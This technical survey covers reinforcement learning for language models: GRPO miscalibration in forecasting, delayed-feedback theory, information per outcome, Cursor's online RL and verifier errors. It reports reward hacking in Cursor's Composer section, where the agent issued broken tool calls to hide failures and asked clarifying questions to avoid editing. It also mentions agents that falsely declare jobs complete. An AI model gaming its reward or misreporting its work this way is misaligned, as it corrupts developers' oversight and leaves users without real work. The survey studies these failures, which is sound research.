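The Brier score discourages overconfidence through rare but large losses. When an event's true probability is 0.7 and the event happens, an agent that reported 1.0 scores 0, while one that reported 0.7 scores −0.09. If the event does not happen, they score −1 and −0.49. Reporting 0.7 scores higher on average only because the overconfident agent's 0.51 disadvantage in 30% of cases outweighs its 0.09 advantage in the other 70%.

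Standard GRPO removes this difference in size when it divides by the group's standard deviation. All the attempts in a group forecast the same event, so the same outcome determines all their rewards. Suppose four attempts give the event probabilities of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. If the event happens, their rewards range from −0.16 to −0.01, with a standard deviation of about 0.06. If it does not, they range from −0.36 to −0.81, with a standard deviation of about 0.17. The division rescales both sets to a standard deviation of 1, so the large differences after a "no" affect training no more than the small ones after a "yes".

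With a true probability of 0.7, the average advantages are as follows.

| Report | Average advantage without the division | Average advantage with the division |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +0.005 | −0.66 |
| 0.7 | +0.015 | −0.03 |
| 0.8 | +0.005 | +0.32 |
| 0.9 | −0.025 | +0.38 |

Without the division, training reinforces the correct report most strongly and makes 0.9 less likely. With the division, it reinforces 0.9 most strongly and makes 0.7 slightly less likely.

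Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, worked out this effect for yes/no outcomes, and Ye and colleagues extended it to questions with several possible answers. The division acts as though each outcome's probability had been divided by the spread of rewards that follows that outcome. For a yes/no question, the model is pushed towards

target = (q / s_yes) / (q / s_yes + (1 − q) / s_no)

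where s_yes and s_no are the standard deviations of the attempts' rewards after each outcome. Suppose the true probability is 0.7 and the spreads are 0.1 for yes and 0.3 for no. Yes then gets a weight of 0.7 / 0.1 = 7 and no gets 0.3 / 0.3 = 1, so the target is 7/8, or 0.875. The formula is exact only for very large groups whose attempts all have the same evidence, and it leaves out a small constant that prevents division by zero.

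The target moves as the model's reports approach it. If the reports cluster tightly around 0.875, the spread after a "no" is about seven times the spread after a "yes", and the target rises to about 0.94. As the reports approach 0.94, the target moves again.

Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on an artificial problem with 20 categories of question, each with its own fixed probability of yes. They used the log score as the reward. After training with standard GRPO, the model gave the lowest available probability, 0.01, in every category with a true probability below 0.5, and the highest, 0.99, in every category above it. They measured calibration by the expected calibration error, which groups forecasts by stated probability and averages the gap between those probabilities and how often the events happened. The error was 0.239 with standard GRPO, 0.002 with GRPO without the division by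 the group's spread, and 0.005 with PPO, which never does that division.

They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on results from a real laboratory experiment to predict whether disrupting a given gene would strongly affect a cell. The calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Accuracy, counted as being on the right side of 50%, was 67% with the division and 68% without it, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would not have noticed the problem.

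Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in a much larger model that forecast news events. When the reward was the log score, the model's Brier score after training was 0.779 with the division and 0.687 without it. It was 0.731 before training, so training with the division made the forecasts worse. The two trained versions did not differ significantly in accuracy.

Dividing by the spread does not always cause overconfidence. If the spreads are equal, as they are when the attempts' reports are scattered evenly around 0.5, it has no effect on the target. It can also make the target too low. Suppose the true probability is still 0.7 but the model's reports are mostly low, so that the spread is 0.3 after a "yes" and 0.1 after a "no". The target is then about 0.44, which is on the wrong side of 50%. With three or more possible answers, the division can shift probability from one answer to another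 without making the forecast more confident overall. Ye and colleagues prove that it makes a forecast more confident, or leaves it unchanged, when the more likely outcomes have smaller spreads.

The distortion also disappears when the outcome is certain. A mathematics problem has one correct answer, so there is no second outcome whose weight could change. This helps explain why GRPO could work well in mathematics but fail at forecasting.

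### Training on real events

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) used the negative Brier score as the reward to train a 14-billion-parameter model on Polymarket questions. The model read each question with news headlines from before the forecast date and gave one probability. It went through 10,000 questions once, in date order. The researchers tested it on 1,265 questions whose forecast dates all came after the last training question had resolved.

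With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without the division. Many of the standard GRPO forecasts were exactly 0 or 1. Asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press appearance with Emmanuel Macron, the model reasoned that the chance was "extremely low, almost zero" and reported 0.000. An extreme forecast can be right, since some questions are nearly settled when a forecaster sees them, but it is a mistake to report exactly 0 for something that could happen.

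Removing the division led to a different failure. Some answers switched between English and Chinese mid-sentence, and others broke off or turned into gibberish. The Brier score depends only on the final probability, so it does not directly reward readable reasoning. The researchers added penalties for unexpected non-English text, for nonsense and for failing to explain the answer. An answer with no readable probability received −1, the same as a completely wrong forecast. With these penalties and a larger training set, 13.1% of forecasts were extreme and gibberish became less common, though some broken phrases remained.

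For the larger set, the researchers added 100,000 questions that software generated without human labelling. They also replaced GRPO with ReMax, an algorithm that subtracts a baseline but does not divide by the spread. On the test questions, the average of seven forecasts from this model had a Brier score of 0.190. OpenAI's o1, a leading reasoning model at the time, scored 0.202, and the original 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.215. Polymarket's prices at the same moments scored 0.151.

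The result shows that a small model can learn a lot from noisy outcomes, but the lead over o1 is modest. The Brier score of an averaged forecast is never worse than the average score of the individual forecasts, so part of the lead may come from the averaging. The model trained on the larger set with GRPO without the division scored 0.192, which was not statistically significantly different from o1's score. The gap to the market was more than three times as large as the lead over o1.

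Turtel and colleagues also simulated placing one bet on each question against the market price. The seven-forecast average made a profit of $52, compared with $39 for o1. A forecaster that is less accurate than the market overall can still make money if it is right often enough when the two disagree. However, the simulation assumes that a trader could always buy at the last quoted price plus one cent.

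*Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 guest post on Thinking Machines' site by the forecasting company Mantic, describes a similar experiment with a larger model. Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, on about 10,000 questions about whether an event would happen by a certain date. Separate research agents had already collected the evidence. The model gave a probability distribution over possible dates for the event, and software used it to calculate the probability that the event would happen before the deadline.

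Mantic also used GRPO without the division, with the Brier score as the reward. It found training more stable with the Brier score than with the log score, possibly because the Brier score is bounded, so no single forecast can produce a very large penalty. With pass/fail rewards, every attempt in a group can get the same reward, which leaves the trainer nothing to compare. Scoring probabilities mostly avoids this, even in a group of eight, because two attempts rarely report exactly the same number and so their rewards almost always differ.

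Mantic tested the model on questions from a Metaculus tournament. On Metaculus's scale, forecasting 50% on every question scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Without the prepared research and the tool for describing dates, training added only 3 points. The test's main weakness is that the tournament took place in the second quarter of 2025, while the training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, so the model may have learned facts about the test period from the outcomes of other questions. Turtel and colleagues ruled this out by testing only on later events.

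Both projects scored each forecast against a single outcome. In an Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) argues that a market price is a better target because it is less noisy. Levy first tested the effect of noise on school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. In one version, the reward compared the model's answer with the correct number. In another, it compared the answer with a random draw of either 0 or 100, with the correct number as the percentage chance of drawing 100. After 512 examples, the model gave the correct number about 75% of the time in the first version and 65% in the second. It did so 67.5% of the time when the reward covered only the format of the answer, so the noisy outcomes had taught it nothing useful.

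Levy then trained small models to match current prices on Polymarket's 512 most heavily traded questions. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, came closer to the prices than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model. The comparison favours the small model because it was trained to match market prices and Claude was not. Because the reward is highest when a model copies the market, it also doesn't train the model to correct the market's mistakes.

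When Levy used outcomes instead, the models ended up answering 50% to every question. He blamed the noise, but later added a note that keeping GRPO's division had weakened his results on outcomes. The division usually pushes forecasts towards 0 or 1, so it does not obviously explain the 50% answers. The small scale of the experiments may matter more. Turtel and colleagues and Mantic made progress with single outcomes, but each used about 10,000 questions or more.

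### Rewarding a guess as well as its probability

Many questions about the future have no fixed list of answers. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a model, OpenForecaster, on about 52,000 such questions, written by language models from past news. A later question, written by the same method, was who would be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025. The model had to give one answer and the probability that it was right, and another language model checked whether the answer matched the true one.

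The researchers compared three rewards. The first was 1 for a correct answer, regardless of the probability the model gave. It improved accuracy but damaged calibration so badly that the model would have scored better by giving every answer a probability of 0.

The second was a version of the Brier score for a single guess. If the model reports probability p, it earns 2p − p² when the guess is right and −p² when it is wrong. If the guess has a true chance c of being right, the average reward is 2cp − p². This is highest when p equals c, where it is c², so the rule rewards reporting an honest probability. The model therefore gains little by searching for an unlikely answer. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns at most 0.01 on average, hardly more than the 0 it gets for answering "Unknown" with a probability of 0. The model trained this way answered "Unknown" on about 40% of the questions.

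The third reward was the sum of the first two. The same guess is then worth 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11, about eleven times as much, so the model has more incentive to look for an answer even when it is unlikely to be right. The added term does not depend on p, so the best probability to report is still c. With this reward, "Unknown" fell from 40% to about 4% of answers. Accuracy was higher than with either reward alone, and the Brier score matched that of the model trained only on the Brier score. The validation set had only 207 questions, so small differences in the scores mean little, but the drop in "Unknown" answers is too large to be chance.

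For yes/no questions, Chandak and colleagues used the Brier score alone. A model that always answers 50% loses 0.25 per question and can do better whenever it has any useful evidence. The combined reward addresses a problem that arises when the model must propose the possible answers itself.

### Finding evidence and reporting probabilities

In all these experiments on news events, except for an unsuccessful attempt by Levy, the model made its forecasts from evidence that someone else had collected. Ye and colleagues instead trained an agent, AlphaBet, to do the research itself. AlphaBet starts from GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model with 106 billion parameters. It can search an archive of news articles published no later than the forecast date, read them and run calculations before it assigns a probability to each possible outcome.

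The agent forecasts each event on several dates before it resolves, and the trainer scores every forecast against the same final outcome. This turned the 1,028 training events into 3,965 forecasting tasks. Forecasts made a month before an election and the day before it should differ because different evidence is available on each date. The Brier score is proper for each date separately, so the agent gets its best average score by reporting the probability that the evidence available on that date supports.

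Many of these questions have more than two possible answers, so the Brier score adds up the squared errors for all the answers and runs from 0 to 2. The results are therefore not comparable with those of Turtel and colleagues. Training reduced the score from 0.731 to 0.626 on held-out events from Forecast-Dojo, which also supplied the training events, and from 0.612 to 0.528 on FutureX, a separate benchmark. Assigning equal probabilities to all the answers would have scored 0.771 on Forecast-Dojo, only slightly worse than the model before training, and 0.680 on FutureX.

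Forecasting each event on several dates accounts for part of the gain. When Ye and colleagues trained the agent on one date per event, with the same number of attempts at each training step, it scored 0.668 on Forecast-Dojo and 0.540 on FutureX. On Forecast-Dojo, the extra dates improved the score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before the event's close, but by only 0.017 for those made in the last three days.

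A poor forecast can come from poor research or from poor use of its findings. Ye and colleagues show that a proper score separates the two. The information gap is the average loss from working with the evidence the agent found instead of everything in the archive. The reporting gap is the average loss from giving a probability other than the one the agent's evidence supports.

Suppose an agent finds evidence that supports a 60% chance on each of two yes/no questions, but reports 90% on both. The full archive would have supported 80% on the first and 40% on the second. Under the Brier score for a single probability, the information gap is the average of 0.2² and 0.2², or 0.04, and the reporting gap is 0.3², or 0.09. The total, 0.13, equals the average squared distance between the reports and the full-archive probabilities, (0.1² + 0.5²)/2.

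The reward encourages the agent to reduce both gaps, but it does not show which one has shrunk. To find out, Ye and colleagues saved the articles that the original model and AlphaBet had each found, then had several models forecast from each set without doing further research. Every model's Brier score was 0.011 to 0.016 better with AlphaBet's articles than with the original model's. When both read the same articles, AlphaBet scored 0.058 to 0.060 better than the original model. Most of the measured gain therefore came from better use of evidence. Even with no articles, AlphaBet beat the original model by 0.035, so much of what it learned was probably a better general sense of how confident to be.

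Ye and colleagues also let the agent keep a notebook from one forecast date to the next. With the notebook it scored 0.630 on Forecast-Dojo, slightly worse than the 0.626 it scored without one. They suggest the reward may be responsible, because each forecast earned its own score on its own date, so a useful note earned no credit for the later forecasts it improved.

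## What short cycles do for learning speed

Fast feedback can mean high throughput, with many outcomes arriving each day, or short delay, with each outcome arriving soon after the attempt. A trainer can have high throughput and a long delay at the same time. The amount of information in each outcome is separate from both, and a quick outcome can contain almost none.

### Delay and throughput

Suppose an agent makes 500 attempts a day and each result takes one day to arrive. In 90 days, the trainer can make about 90 successive updates, each based on the latest policy's results. If each result takes 90 days instead, no results arrive for the first 90 days. After that, 500 arrive every day, as in the first case, but they come from the policy of 90 days earlier.

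The trainer can now update daily too, but these updates are less useful because all the results that arrive between days 91 and 180 come from the original policy, which did not change in the first 90 days. The first evidence of whether any update helped arrives around day 181. In a year, the trainer gets about four chances to see how the last change worked and revise the policy in response, compared with more than 360 when outcomes take a day. Using more computers to run more attempts would not give the trainer more of these chances.

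### What delay costs in theory

Most theory on delayed feedback concerns a simpler problem, the multi-armed bandit. A learner chooses repeatedly from a fixed list of options and sees only the reward of the option it chose. A website that picks an advert for each visitor has this problem, and it must often pick one for the next visitor before it has data on whether the previous visitor clicked. Regret is the total reward the learner loses compared with choosing the best single option every time.

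The cost of delay depends on whether the options keep the same average reward, as Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, showed. If the averages stay the same, delay adds a limited amount to the regret:

regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + Σ ΔᵢGᵢ

Here Δᵢ is the gap in average reward between the best option and option i. Gᵢ is the largest number of results for option i outstanding at once, averaged over possible runs.

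Suppose one way of doing a task succeeds 50% of the time and another succeeds 40% of the time. At 500 attempts a day with a one-day delay, at most 500 results are outstanding, so the learner loses at most 0.1 × 500 = 50 successes to the delay. With a 90-day delay, up to 45,000 results are outstanding and the learner loses at most 4,500 successes. This loss happens only once, so it becomes negligible over millions of attempts.

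Delay increases regret more when the rewards can change arbitrarily from one round to the next. For a constant delay of d rounds, Joulani and colleagues run d + 1 copies of the learner in turn, so that each copy has its last result before it chooses again. But each copy learns from only one in every d + 1 results. If regret without delay grows with the square root of the number of rounds, as it typically does, this method multiplies the guaranteed limit on regret by √(d + 1). For a delay of 99 rounds, the limit is ten times higher, however many rounds are played.

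Later algorithms reduced this cost. An older limit for k options and n rounds, which *Adapting to Delays and Data in Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandits* (2020) cites, was √(dkn log k), so a long delay and a long list of options made each other worse. Zimmert and Seldin (2019), in *An Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Bandits with Arbitrary Delays*, separated the two effects. Apart from a constant factor, their limit is

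√(kn) + √(D log k)

where D is the sum of all the delays. With 100 options and a constant delay of 100 rounds, the older limit is about 215√n and the newer one about 31√n, again ignoring constants. No algorithm can improve on the newer limit by more than a constant factor in the worst case. A learner need not know in advance whether the rewards will change, since *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2022) gives a single algorithm that is close to optimal either way when the delay is constant.

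*Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback* (Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour, 2020) gave the first limits on regret under delayed feedback for agents that take many steps, each affecting what they can do next. For m attempts with total delay D, regret grows roughly as √(m + D) if each result reveals the cost of every action the agent could have taken. If each result reveals only the costs of the actions taken, and those costs can change arbitrarily, the paper's limit is the larger (m + D)^(2/3).

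Later algorithms reduced the regret added by delay in this harder case to the order of √D. Kulkarni, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs*, kept that rate and improved the other part of the regret bound, which now grows with the square root of the number of situations the agent can face rather than the number itself. Their method deliberately adds delay by evaluating each policy on attempts that later policies make, and the learner keeps updating in the meantime. The added delay does not make regret grow at a faster rate, because the policy changes little from one attempt to the next, so later attempts remain informative about the earlier policy.

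These guarantees do not carry over directly to language-model agents. The result for options with fixed average rewards assumes that delays do not depend on outcomes. But a faulty program may crash within seconds while a successful one runs for an hour, so failures are overrepresented in the first results to arrive. Regret also counts every reward lost during learning. That suits a product whose users suffer from bad suggestions, but a developer who trains an agent in a sandbox cares mainly about the final policy.

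Bandit theory also suggests that frequent updates are not always necessary. In a batched bandit, the learner sees its results only at the end of each batch. According to *Batched bandit problems* (2015), about log₂(log T) batches of suitable sizes are enough for regret to grow at the best possible worst-case rate over T rounds, which is about four batches for a million rounds. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019) finds that the number of batches needed grows just as slowly with T when there are many options. It also finds that reaching the lower regret possible when the best option is clearly better takes on the order of log T batches, or about 14 for a million rounds. *Practical and Optimal Algorithm for Linear Contextual Bandits with Rare Parameter Updates* (2026) describes similar results for choices that depend on context, such as what a website knows about a visitor.

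Training an agent probably requires more updates than this because, unlike a bandit learner, an agent cannot try every option from the start. A coding agent may have almost no chance of finding a particular fix until earlier updates have made it better at searching the code. Each update changes which solutions the agent is likely to try, and the next update depends on the results of those attempts. GRPO also limits the size of each update, so a large change in behaviour takes many updates.

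### How much information an outcome carries

Information theory measures how much an outcome reveals by how hard it was to predict. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, a pass/fail verdict carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is at most 1 bit, when success and failure are equally likely. If only 1% of attempts succeed, it is about 0.08 bits, because the trainer could have guessed "fail" and been right 99 times out of 100.

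| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Bits from 500 attempts | Chance that a group of 8 contains both a success and a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 500 | 99% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 234 | 57% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 40 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 6 | 0.8% |

At a 1% success rate, the agent would need about 6,200 attempts to get as much information as 500 attempts provide at 50%. The last column matters for GRPO because a group of identical rewards gives it no training signal. Training can therefore be slow even when tests finish in a second, if the tasks are too hard. The figures assume every verdict is correct, and errors reduce the information further.

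Partial credit gives an agent more information from each attempt. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, trained an agent to write programs for data-science competitions on the website Kaggle. A program that fails at once earns −10, and one that fails later earns 0.1 more for each milestone it reached, such as loading the data or training a model. A valid submission earns its actual competition score, usually between −1 and 1. A separate copy of the original model, which training never changes, inserts the print statements that record the milestones, because Yang and colleagues expected that an agent that wrote its own would learn to print the milestones without reaching them.

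Another approach is to make success more common. In *Agent-RLVR*, Da, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the same model Golubev and colleagues used, on 817 coding tasks. When the agent failed a task, a stronger model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote guidance for a second attempt, such as a plan, an explanation of a test failure or a pointer to the right file. The researchers graded the new attempt with tests. They then paired each success with a failure on the same task and used direct preference optimization (DPO) to make the agent more likely to produce the successful version. The agent received no guidance during evaluation.

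The agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 9.4% to 22.4%. Training without guidance brought it to 19.8%, so guidance accounts for only 2.6 points of the gain. That is less than the uncertainty of about 3.6 points that Da and colleagues report for the final score. Guidance also raised the share of tasks solved at least once in 32 tries from 34.2% to 38.4%. Using a separate model to choose the best of 32 patches raised the score to 27.8%, but that measures the agent and the selector together.

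Some of the training examples came from Claude, so part of the improvement may be imitation of a stronger model. Da and colleagues ran only one round of collecting attempts and updating the weights, and they expected training on fresh attempts to do better. Golubev and colleagues trained on fresh attempts and reached 39.0%, though they used more tasks and different agent software.

### Is reinforcement learning inefficient?

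The information from each attempt looks even smaller relative to the computing needed to produce it. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord compares reinforcement learning with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Each pretraining token can provide up to 16 bits of information at first and, by Ord's estimate, about 3 bits for most of the process. A reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it gets a single pass/fail verdict. Ord estimates that the longest agent tasks of 2025 take over a million tokens per verdict, so they provide roughly a millionth as much information per unit of computing as pretraining.

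Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* makes a similar estimate, of about a thousand times less information per token when an attempt contains thousands of tokens. LoRA leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. If reinforcement learning provides little information, a very small set should be enough to hold it, and the company tested this. One mathematics run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, which provided at most 320,000 bits of information. Training the smallest possible LoRA for the 8-billion-parameter model, which had 3 million weights, worked as well as training the whole model. This fits the estimate but does not prove it, since a model that already has a skill may need only a small change to use it more often.

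Ord cautions that his figures are upper limits, and that a model may learn less from either method. He adds that partial credit can raise the limit for reinforcement learning, and that some information is more valuable than other information. Whether an attempt succeeded always matters to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty online comment rarely matters.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay its author calls speculative, tries to explain why reinforcement learning often improves a model noticeably within ten updates, which would be puzzling if only the number of bits mattered. It argues that pretraining uses nearly all its bits to predict text that has little to do with the task, while every bit from a pass/fail verdict is about success at the task. Pretraining and further training on similar material first bring the model close to the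 desired behaviour. Reinforcement learning then needs few bits to reach it, but could not teach a language from nothing.

The essay supports this by claiming that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning, even though imitation provides a signal at every token. Da and colleagues' results give that claim little support. Their agent reached 20.8% by imitating successful attempts, close to the 22.4% it reached with their full method. However, the full method used a single round of DPO, which is a weak test of reinforcement learning.

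Both sides agree that getting a verdict on a long attempt takes a lot of compute. A million tokens is enough for one attempt at a very long task or a hundred attempts of 10,000 tokens each. At a 50% success rate, the single attempt yields 1 bit of information and the hundred attempts yield 100. They disagree about how far a developer can get with so little information. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord uses OpenAI's published results to estimate that 10,000 times more compute for reinforcement learning gives the same gain as 100 times more compute when the model answers questions. A constant shortage of information cannot explain that by itself, because it would multiply the compute needed for every gain by the same factor. But if attempts grow longer as training continues, the information per token keeps falling, which could explain part of the pattern.

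### Training on users' responses at Cursor

Cursor has used short cycles in two products. The older one, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion, which the user can accept with one key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the user would accept with probability p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

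0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. Releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next update took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions per request therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The main gain was that users saw fewer suggestions they didn't want.

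Composer has the five-hour cycle described earlier. Jackson and colleagues compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users at the same time. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and its responses came 10.3% faster. Cursor measured these gains itself and gave no margins of error. It also did not compare the five-hour cycle with a slower one, so the results show that training on users' responses can work, but not how much the speed of the cycle helped.

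Cursor can update this often because its throughput is high. Jackson and colleagues describe the reward as noisy even when all the data come from the current version, and each cycle uses billions of tokens. A company that got 500 outcomes a day would have about 100 after five hours. If users kept half of the edits, chance alone would typically move that share by about 5 percentage points, enough to hide an improvement of 2%. The company would have to wait longer between updates or accept much noisier ones.

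Composer also learned to exploit its reward. Cursor at first discarded any example in which the agent made a broken tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. The agent learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of its training data. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as bad examples.

The other exploit was harder to recognize. Part of the reward depended on the agent's edits, so Composer could avoid the penalty for bad code by writing none. It began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. A question is often the right response to a vague request, but nothing in the reward limited how many the agent asked, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. The team noticed the drop in its monitoring and changed the reward.

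Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in a live product, because users who need work done will notice. This argument is less convincing for the clarifying questions, since each one may look reasonable to the user who receives it, and the problem was visible only in the overall editing rate. A short cycle lets developers correct such a problem quickly, but it also lets a new exploit reach users within hours and grow over several updates in a day.

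### Long attempts and stale data

Attempts by coding agents vary greatly in length. Suppose eight machines each run one attempt, and seven finish in ten minutes while the last takes two hours. If the trainer waits for all eight, seven machines sit idle for 110 minutes each, wasting about 80% of the machine time. Asynchronous training avoids this idle time.

Frequent updates make training data stale. If the trainer updates the policy every ten minutes, a two-hour attempt comes from a policy that is about twelve versions old by the time it finishes. This is a problem because the standard update estimates how to improve a policy by averaging over actions drawn from that same policy. Jain gives this as the reason for releasing new versions of Tab quickly, since after each update the data on hand come from the previous model.

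Trainers can partly correct for this by weighting the data. Thinking Machines Lab multiplies the advantage at each token by

probability under the current policy / probability under the policy that produced it

If the old policy chose a command 10% of the time and the current one chooses it 20% of the time, the command counts double. The correction becomes unreliable when the policies differ a lot. A command whose probability has risen from 0.1% to 10% has a weight of 100, so one lucky attempt can dominate an update. Small differences also compound over a long attempt. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more likely, the whole attempt has become about 21,000 times more likely. Weighting each token separately avoids this compounding, but it ignores how changes in earlier tokens affect which situations the agent reaches later. No weighting can supply results for actions the old policy never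 tried.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* describes language models as unusually sensitive to stale data. Earlier game-playing systems learned from large stores of old attempts, but language model training can collapse because of even tiny numerical differences between the software that generates attempts and the software that updates the weights. The author suggests that pretraining has tuned the weights so finely that almost any slightly wrong update does harm, but this explanation is untested. Old data can still be useful, since Da and colleagues more than doubled their agent's success rate with one batch of attempts collected in advance.

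Staleness depends on how much the policy has changed since the results were collected. Results stay current as long as the weights stay the same, even for 90 days, but they can go stale within an hour if the trainer makes large updates. Smaller or less frequent updates therefore reduce staleness, but the policy then improves more slowly.

### Why agents can drift towards quick actions

When some actions take much longer than others, asynchronous training can also change what the agent learns to do. Yang and colleagues saw this in a competition to predict which online requests for a free pizza would succeed. The agent's programs varied widely in running time early in training, but their average running time then fell drastically. The agent settled on a simple statistical model that ran in under a second and scored 0.64, only slightly below the 0.65 of a slower method. However, it had stopped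 trying slower programs that might have done better.

Yang and colleagues explain the drift by counting finished attempts. If the policy chooses action x with probability π(x), and x takes time t(x), they estimate that a period of length T produces about π(x)T / t(x) results for x. Suppose an agent is equally likely to choose a one-minute program with an advantage of 0.1 and a ten-minute program with an advantage of 0.5. The quick program's total influence on the update is proportional to 0.1 / 1 = 0.1, and the slow one's to 0.5 / 10 = 0.05, so training would favour the quick program twice as strongly even though its advantage is a fifth as large.

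The researchers' correction multiplies each action's contribution to the update by that action's running time. The times cancel, leaving influences of 0.1 and 0.5. To keep the updates from getting too large, the researchers divide each running time by the batch average. They report that the agent then stopped favouring quick programs and did better in the long run.

The counting argument holds if machines divide their time between the two programs according to the policy's probabilities. It does not hold if each machine picks a program, waits for it to finish and then picks again, because the machine will then complete equal numbers of both over a long period, however long each one takes. Quick programs can still gain an advantage there, because time limits cut off slow ones and the first updates arrive while slow programs are still running. Multiplying by running time could overcorrect for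 this and favour slow programs, so developers need to check how their system selects finished attempts before applying the correction.

With both the time correction and partial credit, a 3-billion-parameter agent trained separately for each competition did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model from 2024, on 8 of 12 competitions. Its average advantage across all 12 was 22%. That figure measures the benefit of specialized training as a whole, not the effect of the time correction.

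### From short tasks to long ones

Short tasks give a trainer more verdicts per day and per unit of computing, so a developer would like to train an agent on short tasks and use it on long ones. This could work because a small improvement in per-step reliability, which an agent could learn on short tasks, can have a large effect on long ones. If any mistake ruins the task, an agent that completes each step correctly 99% of the time completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it completes the task about 90% of the time.

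However, this argument relies on training on short tasks the agent already does well, and Ord points out that such training yields little information per attempt. At a 99% success rate, each pass/fail verdict carries about 0.08 bits, and at 99.9% about 0.01. The arithmetic also treats a long task as a series of independent short ones. Real agents can notice and repair mistakes, which makes long tasks easier than the arithmetic implies, but they can also fail in ways that short tasks do not test.

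*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents that carry out long tasks, describes failures such as losing track of an earlier decision, declaring a half-finished job complete and gradually drifting from the goal. An agent has little opportunity to make these mistakes in a five-step task, so training on such tasks does little to teach it to avoid them. Chen and colleagues also found that a single verdict at the end becomes less informative as tasks get longer, and that researchers respond by adding feedback on individual steps.

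The length of task that leading models can complete has grown roughly exponentially. Developers have also been training on longer tasks, so this growth does not by itself show that skills learned on short tasks carry over to longer ones. Chen and colleagues add that the software around a model, which manages its memory and retries failed steps, can let the same model complete longer tasks.

Ord is sceptical that reinforcement learning produces broad skills. He recalls that training DeepMind's systems on one Atari game usually made it harder for them to learn another. Those systems began with no general knowledge, so they are a weak guide to language models, which start from pretraining on a wide range of text. The evidence from Golubev and colleagues' coding agent is more relevant but inconclusive. The agent made most of its gain while limited to 40 steps per attempt, and training with twice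 as many steps barely changed its scores on newer tasks. Those scores do not separate long tasks from short ones. A direct test would train two copies of a model with the same amount of compute, one on short tasks and one on long ones, and compare them on new long tasks.

Cursor is preparing for longer cycles instead of relying on transfer. As Composer takes on longer work, Jackson and colleagues expect fewer but clearer responses from users, because each user will be judging a finished piece of work rather than a single edit.

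## Wrong verdicts and lucky results

A reward can mislead a trainer in two ways. The verifier can make a mistake, as when a checker rejects a correct decimal because the answer key has a fraction. Or the verifier can correctly report an outcome that came down to luck, as when an agent loses money on a contract that cost 40 cents and had an even chance of paying $1. A better verifier would fix the first problem but not the second, because the agent did lose the money.

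Averaging over many outcomes removes most of the effect of luck. Over a thousand independent purchases like that one, the agent's average profit will be close to the expected 10 cents. Averaging also removes the scatter from a verifier's random errors, whose probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, but leaves a predictable shift in the average. It does not reduce systematic errors, which depend on what the agent wrote. For example, a checker that rejects every answer ending in a full stop will keep doing so however many answers are averaged.

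### A model of verifier errors

The usual model of random errors has two numbers. The false-positive rate, a, is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and the false-negative rate, b, is the share of correct answers that it rejects. If the agent's true pass rate is t, the observed pass rate is

(1 − b)t + a(1 − t) = a + (1 − a − b)t

Suppose the verifier passes 10% of incorrect attempts (a = 0.1) and fails 20% of correct ones (b = 0.2), and training raises an agent's true pass rate from 30% to 50%. The measured pass rate rises from 31% to 45%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 14. The random scatter in each measured rate is about the same as before, and the number of attempts needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size, so telling the two versions apart takes (20/14)², or about twice, as many attempts.

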